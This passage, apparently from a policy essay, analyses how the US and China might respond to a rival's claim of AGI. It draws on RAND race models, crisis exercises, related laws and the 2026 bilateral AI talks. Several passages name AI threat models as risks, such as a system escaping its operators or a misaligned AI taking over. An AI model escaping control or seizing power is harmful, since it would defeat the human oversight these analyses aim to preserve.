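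Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the crash. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems. In April, a US congressional committee called for tighter chip controls, and the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The government reversed course on the H20 in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

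Both sides of the debate over controls cited DeepSeek, some as a threat that called for stricter controls and others as proof that controls didn't work and should be loosened. DeepSeek did not lead to the national AI plan of July 2025, which Trump had ordered on 23 January, four days before the crash.

### Why AGI would be harder to verify

The national cases differ greatly in how soon outsiders could get a firm answer:

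| What outsiders wanted to know | Evidence | Time to a fairly firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was Sputnik in orbit? | Radio signals and tracking | Hours |
| How capable was DeepSeek R1? | Anyone could run the published model | Days |
| Had the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949? | Radioactive dust | About three weeks |
| How many Soviet missiles were there? | Spy planes, then satellites | About four years |
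| Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Benchmarks and everyday use | None after three months |

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from the particles that drift across borders, and a satellite when it passes overhead, but AGI has no comparable signature. Foreign analysts can photograph data centres and estimate their electricity use, but a large data centre might be training a highly capable model, running an ordinary chatbot or standing half empty. A country that wanted others to believe it had AGI would have to supply the evidence itself, as Moscow did with Sputnik and DeepSeek did by releasing its model weights.

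A Chinese claim about a secret AGI could therefore lead to something like the missile gap. American politicians who wanted more spending would have a motive to believe the claim, and companies seeking contracts might agree with them. A president with contrary intelligence might be unable to publish it without revealing its source, which was part of Eisenhower's difficulty. The NSA's secret benchmark could help a president judge Chinese models that the agency can obtain, but it would do little to persuade anyone who can't see the results. The money might already be committed by the time better evidence arrived.

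This history is a limited guide. These cases are famous because they changed policy, while surprises that changed nothing are easy to forget, so strong reactions look more typical than they probably are. The company claims help correct this impression because they changed almost nothing, but they came from firms with products to sell, not from governments. Cold War governments also owned their bombs and rockets, whereas companies own today's frontier models.

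The missile gap was a dispute about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Better photographs could settle it because everyone agreed on what a missile was. People who disagree about what AGI means could not settle whether a model qualifies just by getting better evidence about it.

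## What models and simulated crises suggest governments would do

A government whose rival claimed to have AGI would have to decide how to respond long before anyone could tell whether the claim was true. No government has faced that decision. Game theorists have worked out what governments with given aims should do in a race to AGI, and researchers have asked officials and experts to role-play AGI crises. Neither shows what real leaders would do, but both help identify which beliefs would matter most.

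### When racing is the best choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to one choice that two countries make at the same time. Each can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first. Four quantities determine what they should do:

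- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- B is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- c is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates, for example because an AI system escapes control or helps someone make a weapon.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.

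If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger than the gain, a country is no longer better off accelerating when its rival holds back.

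Suppose, purely as an illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the payoffs are:

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 5 | Payoffs if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for that country, 53 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

When c is 5, a country whose rival holds back gets 77 by accelerating and only 70 by waiting. When c is 20, accelerating gets it only 62, so it should wait. But if its rival accelerates, it should still accelerate too, because that gets it 50 instead of 38. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

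Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do. Under these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, which is 12 / 20, or 60%, in the example. If news of a Chinese crash programme lowered Washington's estimate of that probability from 70% to 50%, Washington should accelerate, even if it had learned nothing new about the technology.

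The result also depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If it is, a country that joins a rival in racing adds no danger, so racing is always its best reply. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second racer added more than 12 points of harm, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

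They also treat the two countries as equals, which doesn't fit the American lead. Suppose the United States would be first 80% of the time if both chose the same pace, 90% if it alone accelerated and 60% if China alone did. With A − B still at 60, accelerating while the other country did not would be worth 6 to the United States and 12 to China. If c were 10, only China would want to break a mutual slowdown, and the United States would then want to accelerate too. These invented numbers illustrate why a leader might favour a slowdown that a follower would reject.

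In a second version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and p is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. Until then the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline pace, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country picks one pace and keeps it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

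With c at 5, the part in square brackets is 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C needs to exceed F by only about 0.8, but if the chance is 50%, C needs to exceed it by 7. A country that would gain from accelerating therefore finds restraint harder as AGI seems closer. An official claim to be close to AGI could have this effect even if it were false.

If countries can respond to each other's past behaviour, each can also promise to hold back as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently if it doesn't. The threat works only if they can detect acceleration, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so strongly.

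In both versions of the model, the race ends when AGI arrives, and everyone knows that it has. A declaration would end the contest to be first if the rival believed it. The model gives both governments the same information, so it can't represent a declaration that the rival doubts.

### The cases for and against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before criticising it. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it first will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gets that power, and that another country is racing or soon will be.

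Supporters of racing add that slowing down may not make AI much safer. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and such models may eventually do some of the research themselves. AI could also speed up AI research enough to quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. If all this were true, a government that waited for its rival to show restraint would take a very large risk.

The assumption about rivals currently looks weakest. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which fits Beijing's cautious official language. But if the American government raced because it expected China to, it could easily cause China to race too.

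Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racers underestimate the danger. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, people misuse an obedient one, a country attacks to stop its rival, a series of smaller shocks breaks down society, or people gradually hand over control. Making AI systems do what their designers intend would directly solve only the first problem. Small risks also add up. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The real risks may not be independent, since an AI system that reliably obeys people is less likely to take over but easier to misuse.

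Speed also makes safety research harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are useful mainly if a developer can stop when a model fails, and a developer in a race has strong reasons not to stop. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better models can't speed up legislatures much.

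Reaching AGI first may also benefit a country less than it expects. It would probably need to be far ahead of other countries to dominate them. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because foreign spies can steal a model's trained parameters and rivals can train on its answers or sabotage the data centres that run it. These arguments seem strong while the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models is only a few months. They would be weaker if AI began to improve itself quickly, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether it will.

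Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table doesn't quite support their conclusion. In their account, supporters of racing give each country 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers. A country still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Holding back against a racing rival would be better only if the payoff for mutual racing were below 0, and they say they are unsure whether it is. Their case therefore rests mainly on the claim that a country can use deterrence and cooperation to influence whether its rival races.

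Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by political scientists and AI experts. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The longer it lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. Faster progress that rivals could observe would shorten this period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret their actions.

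In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. He also worries that automated military systems could escalate a clash before anyone had time to intervene.

Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but a race gives companies and governments more reason to hide these things. A declaration would need to come with evidence to reduce the uncertainty that worries her. Without it, the rival would still be unsure about the technology and would have a new reason to fear the worst.

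### Bargaining between nuclear powers

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. The rival could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

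North Korea is his main example. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. By the same reasoning, an AGI that made China or the United States much richer would not let it conquer the other.

Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If Beijing declared AGI and then made demands over Taiwan, Washington could still refuse and raise the risk, and Beijing could do the same if the roles were reversed. A declaration would therefore give a government much less bargaining power than it might hope, even if everyone believed the claim.

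He allows that AI could improve the targeting of conventional weapons enough to help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for small groups to obtain, which would endanger both China and the United States.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can say what a superintelligence couldn't do, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their objection is fair if the system far exceeds human ability, but Fearon's argument is much stronger for a system that only matches people, which is all that a declaration of AGI would claim.

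### Attacking to stop a rival

Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a false fear can be as dangerous as a real weapon, because leaders act on what they believe. He examines preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival's progress. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, threats or assassination.

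Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks. A country can protect its AI industry so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that it is better off not attacking. Some of these measures conflict. A government might reassure a rival by leaving its own data centres exposed, since the rival could then punish it for misusing AGI, but this also makes them easier to attack.

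Threats of retaliation work best against large, obvious attacks. Neither China nor the United States could bomb the other's data centres anonymously, and both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Quiet sabotage is harder to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, because it might accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's.

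Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would go to war over AGI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think a government might still attack if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. An official declaration would make the danger harder to dismiss as fiction, but the other two reasons would remain. Covert sabotage therefore seems a much more likely response than open attack.

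Beijing might also prefer not to interfere. Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and then copying and applying the technology. In that case, an American declaration would mostly help Chinese spies work out where to look, and attacking the company that built AGI would destroy technology China hoped to copy.

Mueller advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. A president who announced AGI as proof of permanent American dominance would be making that mistake. In the RAND model's terms, the president would be telling Beijing that A is very large and B very small, which makes racing more attractive.

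### Why the two sides would struggle to check

Both mutual restraint and a believable declaration require a way to check what the other country has done. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both sectors rely on it heavily. To check an agreement, inspectors would have to see so much that they would also learn military and commercial secrets.

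Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI are fundamentally flawed. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by giving it digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This could reduce suspicion about particular weapons, but a watermark wouldn't show whether a model was AGI.

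Brundage is more hopeful, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips from only a few suppliers. Each chip can perform a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could ask it to account for most of the chips' use. He calls the unaccounted-for use "dark compute" and thinks agreements could keep it acceptably small.

If he is right, each country could check how fast the other was developing AI more easily than it could check a claim to have built AGI. Records of chip use might reveal a giant secret training run, but not how capable the resulting model was. Testing the model would show much more, but it would also let the rival look for weaknesses and collect answers for training its own systems.

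### Why a leader might announce, hide or bluff

An announcement without evidence is cheap talk, a claim that is easy to make even if false and so persuades little by itself. A costly signal is something that a government would find hard or expensive to produce if its claim were false. The difference matters because governments have reasons to exaggerate or conceal their strength when they bargain, as Fearon explained in a 1995 article, *Rationalist explanations for war*. Each may therefore misjudge the other, and they may fight a war that both would rather avoid.

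A government that had AGI might announce it to impress allies or to discourage an opponent from starting a fight, since a capability can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. But it might prefer to hide the AGI while using it for research, espionage or military planning. Secrecy would also reduce the risk of theft and sabotage, and might keep the rival from speeding up its own programme.

A government without AGI could bluff to gain some of the same prestige and deterrence, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. The main danger is that a rival that believes the bluff could speed up its own AGI work, tighten export controls or sabotage data centres, just as it would after a true claim, and the bluffer would have no AGI to help it respond. Bluffing is most tempting to a government that needs a short-term boost and expects the truth to remain unclear for a long time.

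A simple calculation illustrates how much a rival should believe. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China has AGI, and that a Chinese government with AGI would announce it 60% of the time. Let b be the chance that a Chinese government without AGI would announce it anyway. After an announcement, the probability that China has AGI is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × b)

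| Chance of a false announcement (b) | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |

The same announcement raises belief that Beijing has AGI to 57% if Beijing rarely bluffs, but only to 18% if it bluffs fairly often. At a bluff rate of 60%, the announcement provides no information, because Beijing would be just as likely to make the claim without AGI as with it. All the inputs are invented, and officials would probably disagree about every one.

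A minister who sincerely announced AGI under a loose definition would still make a false announcement by a stricter one, so vague definitions increase b. The ambiguous Chinese term for AGI and Washington's new name for AI make this problem worse.

Officials should also be more suspicious of an announcement when a government has stronger reasons to hide AGI. If fear of sabotage meant that a Chinese government with AGI would announce it only 20% of the time, an announcement would raise officials' belief that China has AGI to 31% instead of 57%, even with b at 5%.

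Evidence can overcome much of this suspicion. If China also gave a demonstration at which a country with AGI would succeed 80% of the time and a country without it only 4% of the time, success would be 20 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. An observer who had given the claim an 18% chance of being true would then raise that to about 82%, assuming that the demonstration and the announcement are independent pieces of evidence.

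It is hard to find evidence that would persuade the rival without helping it. Publishing the model's parameters would give the rival the system, and mathematical proofs demonstrate only one kind of ability. A government might reasonably show its evidence privately to the rival's officials, but allies and the public would have to rely on someone else's account of it.

### Why a rival might dispute or match the claim

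A rival government's public response to an AGI declaration may not reflect what it believes. Disputing the claim has few downsides, protects national prestige and may calm allies and investors. Officials could publicly dismiss the declaration while ordering emergency work on their own AGI programme.

How strongly governments acted in private would depend on how much they could lose. Suppose an emergency response causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 5 units if the AGI is real. A government should then respond if it thinks the claim is more than 20% likely to be true, so a belief of 57% would justify the response but 18% would not.

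If being unprepared would mean a loss of 20 units instead, the threshold falls to 5%. Officials should then respond even to a claim they consider probably false. They should have responded before the announcement, since they already thought there was a 10% chance that the rival had AGI. A declaration makes the most difference to a moderately worried government, because a complacent one will ignore it and a very frightened one will already be acting.

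As with the missile gap, some officials in a rival government may find a doubtful claim useful and not want to dispute it. Their government could end up disputing the claim abroad while using it at home to justify spending.

A rival could also respond by claiming AGI itself. This would deny the first country the prestige of being the only one to claim it, and both governments already use terms vague enough to allow it. But a matching claim would make both announcements less informative, because each side would know that the other had a reason to claim AGI whether or not it had built it. The first country might also take the reply seriously and speed up its own work.

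Two competing declarations would probably not end the race. Neither government would accept that the other had won, so both would still have a reason to accelerate.

### What happened in RAND's exercises

RAND has explored some of these questions in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a crisis. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through courses of action that their staffs have prepared, and they then recommend a response to the president.

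By late 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. Each lasted about two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies an average of 13 or 14 players per exercise. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry took part. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of simulations.

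The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. It began with American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the second round, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

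In the report, American spies discover China's programme, but in Girven's later summary, China announces it. Officials would have to ask why Beijing made a public announcement, because it might be a bluff or an attempt to win prestige. A secret decision is probably sincere, though the spies could have misunderstood it.

The players had to judge two doubtful technical claims before they could do much else: that China could reach AGI within a year, and that the American company had already done so. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted an agreed way for the government to work with AI companies before a crisis.

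To speed up American progress, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or classified data. Other players were more interested in slowing China down or reaching an understanding with it.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or accelerating American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage took options that might destabilise relations with China more seriously. They also favoured faster and more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they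 defined AGI.

The company's position deserves more attention than it gets in most race models. The company held the evidence, chose when to come forward and wanted public money. A president who wanted to keep such a system secret would need its cooperation.

### Where the models and exercises disagree

The players' reasoning matches the RAND model quite well. The questions they argued about correspond roughly to terms in the model: how much the first country would gain (A − B), how dangerous haste would be (c), how much time remained (p), and whether money, energy and data would speed up progress (x). As Abraham and colleagues would predict, the players most afraid of catastrophe were the most interested in cooperation.

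But the model gives both governments the same view of the risks and rewards. The players couldn't agree on a view even though they represented a single government and had read the same briefing. A real administration would probably be divided too. The side with the president's attention might prevail, so a rival that assumed Washington was calculating a single best reply could easily misread it.

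The model also assumes that governments set the pace of development, while in Two Moonshots the government learned about the breakthrough from a company. An agreement on restraint is harder to keep in that situation, because Washington could sincerely promise to hold back and then discover that an American company had not.

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the players in the exercises who wanted drastic action to prevent a permanent Chinese advantage were overreacting. Real officials could overreact for the same reasons, so the players might still be a good guide to their behavior. But players have only two hours to question the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, and the scenario presents the news as a crisis from the start.

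The exercises are also poor evidence about how much risk real leaders would accept. Players don't have to explain a failed policy to voters or live with a nuclear crisis they helped to start. Those who proposed an understanding with China did not learn whether Beijing would agree to it.

We can learn even less about Beijing from the results, because all the players in Two Moonshots were on the American side and the scenario's designers decided in advance what China would do. The $200 billion Chinese programme is an American assumption, and it is much bolder than anything in China's published plans. The results can't show whether Xi would order such a programme, announce it or respond to an American AGI by speeding up.

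In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise described in its *Red Kraken*. A bipartisan group from two congressional committees played the US government, and an AI agent played China's. The designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Unlike a written scenario, it could respond to the American players' moves. Its training is most useful for predicting cyberattacks, however. China has never had to respond to a declaration of AGI, so the agent couldn't learn from past operations how Chinese leaders would weigh prestige, secrecy and fear.

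Two Moonshots also had an American company claim AGI while China was still trying to build it, so it did not test what American officials would do if Beijing claimed AGI first. RAND could reverse the roles, ask people who have worked with Chinese policymakers to play Beijing, and vary how much evidence China released. If the American players responded as strongly to an announcement without evidence as to a convincing demonstration, Beijing would have good reason to think a bluff could be as dangerous as a true claim.

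## What a declaration would change in law, diplomacy and domestic politics

A declaration of AGI would change very little law directly, because hardly any rule in either country depends on whether AGI exists. It would matter more because officials could cite it to justify using powers they already have, and because rivals and voters would react to it.

### Laws and bills that mention AGI

The clearest reference to AGI in American law is in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. Before the act passed, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that it would require the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI's military implications, and Congress enacted the provision in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives deadlines of 1 April 2026 for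 creating the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress.

According to Lawfare, the committee's job is to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress and plan for systems such as AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold add that its members, senior Pentagon officials, will write the department's policy on evaluating and governing such systems. The committee has to do this work whether or not anyone builds AGI. A Chinese declaration in January would make the work more urgent but would not give the Pentagon new powers.

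An earlier U.S. Senate bill, Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (2025), proposed a similar committee called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. ModernAction, a site that summarises bills, warns that the bill defined AGI broadly, as any AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Officials could have applied that definition to a model that had not yet reached human-level intelligence. The bill also called for defences against hostile AGI and a public report.

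Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in September 2025 with a bill to create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy. Their definition of "artificial superintelligence" included systems that match human performance across most tasks, roughly what others call AGI. Testing requirements would have depended on the computing power used to train a system, so a developer could not have avoided testing by denying that its model was superintelligent.

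### Rules based on computing power or abilities

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does so. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was well above this threshold, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max slightly above it, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking below it. If Beijing declared that a model trained with as little compute as Kimi K2 Thinking was AGI, the presumption would not apply. The European Commission could still designate the model because of its abilities or number of users, and might well cite Beijing's announcement as a reason.

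California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public, so they cover a weak public chatbot but may not cover a far better model that a laboratory uses only internally.

The leading American companies' safety frameworks also mostly depend on specific abilities, but in its 2018 charter OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. A Chinese declaration would make that promise awkward for OpenAI, but the company could easily say that the Chinese project did not share its values.

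### Powers that officials can use at their discretion

An American president would have several ways to act after a declaration, whichever country made it:

- The Commerce Department can require licences for sending technology abroad. It could tighten the limits on chips for China, or restrict foreign use of an American model that the president had just called AGI.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze assets. A president could name Chinese AGI as the threat.
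- The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew from time to time, has let presidents put government orders ahead of private ones. A president could use it to claim chips or data centre capacity.
- Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. They would find it harder to classify research that a company had paid for and done itself.
- A president could try to take control of a laboratory, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Taking over OpenAI would probably require a new law or the company's consent.

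Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and its defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. The party can also put informal pressure on a founder, as Ant's experience shows.

Either government can use these powers before AGI exists. Washington stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models in June 2026 without claiming that the models were AGI. A declaration would mainly make such steps easier to defend politically, though it might help people who want opposite policies. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing declared AGI, opponents of those sales would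 demand an end to them, while Nvidia's allies could reply that the controls had failed. Both sides made similar arguments after DeepSeek released R1.

### How AGI could shift power

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS describes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between China and the United States. Some of their effects require a working system, but others could follow from a claim that enough people believed. The examples below are illustrative and go beyond the CNAS study.

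| CNAS mechanism | Effect that needs a real system | Effect that needs only a believed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Factories and offices produce more | Investors move money to the claimant's companies |
| Influence over the global information environment | AI runs persuasion or censorship on a huge scale | Other countries choose the claimant's AI products |
| New military capabilities | Better cyberattacks, weapons and planning | The rival raises military spending |
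| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | An AI system escapes its operators | The rival cuts corners to catch up, which makes an accident more likely |
| Downstream political effects | Workers lose jobs to AI | Voters demand protection before any jobs have gone |

The effects in the right-hand column could start within days, since they require only that people change their minds. Most of those in the middle column would take much longer, because a government would have to persuade ministries and companies to reorganise around AGI. So, as Stokes argues, possessing AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. RAND has studied when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance and when it brings only temporary gains.

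China emphasizes AI adoption, and a country that put fairly good AI into every factory could gain more than one that reached AGI but used it in only a few laboratories. American officials who treated a Chinese declaration of AGI as proof of dominance would be overlooking adoption, which is the most difficult step.

CNAS also divides the transition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A country that declares AGI is trying to persuade everyone that the third phase has begun. If its rival disputes this, the two governments will be making policy for different phases. After declaring, Beijing might expect the deference due to the only country with AGI, while Washington still thought both were pursuing it. If Washington then claimed to have AGI too, it would be publicly describing the fourth phase, while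 Beijing might privately think the third continued.

Governments can prepare for an AGI declaration without first agreeing on who has AGI. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a "Rideout" strategy of making the American AI industry able to withstand attacks and disruption. A government confident that its own industry could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic at a declaration, whether or not it was true.

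### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States brought technical experts, but the meeting made no meaningful progress (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). China used it partly to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

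Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). But The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text after the summit, and neither government had defined the "standard guardrails" they were supposed to discuss.

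The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published an agreement to continue the dialogue in November and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

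The governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing's, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese text of the agreement did not use the term. This disagreement over a name did no visible harm, but a disagreement over whether one country had built AGI would be much harder to leave unresolved.

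By November the plans were a little more specific. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. The plans also included a channel for either side to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

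The results the two governments published came from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and neither appears to have published any from a separate November session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

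Bessent described a more definite result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It quotes Xi as saying the two countries should communicate more about AI's risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The two leaders may have agreed on a principle that only Washington has so far described as a commitment.

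### Would a declaration help the talks or wreck them?

A declaration could make the talks more serious. CNAS recommends that Washington put AGI's possible emergence on the agenda with China, but neither government's published agenda appears to include it. If one government said it had AGI, the other would urgently want to know who controlled the system and what would happen if it escaped. Those questions fit the dialogue's existing subjects, testing and human oversight.

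A Chinese declaration would also weaken Washington's basis for agreeing to talk. In May, Bessent said the discussions were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The administration might see any limit on AI as a trap if it believed it had lost the lead, or decide that Beijing was negotiating in bad faith if it did not believe the claim. An American declaration would surprise Beijing less, since China already trails in most tests, but Chinese officials could suspect that Washington now wanted limits to preserve its advantage.

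The talks have so far continued despite hostility. Washington announced new restrictions on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump and Xi met anyway. A disputed declaration would probably not end contact, though it could easily turn the next session into an argument about the claim. A declaration that came with new chip controls or demands over Taiwan would be much more dangerous, mainly because of those demands.

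Advance notice could reduce the damage. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. They did not have to trust each other's intentions for this to be useful. Washington and Beijing could similarly promise each other a day's notice of any official AGI claim, including the system's name and the definition of AGI being used. The incident channel would be an obvious place to send this notice once it has staff.

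### Limits that don't mention AGI

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

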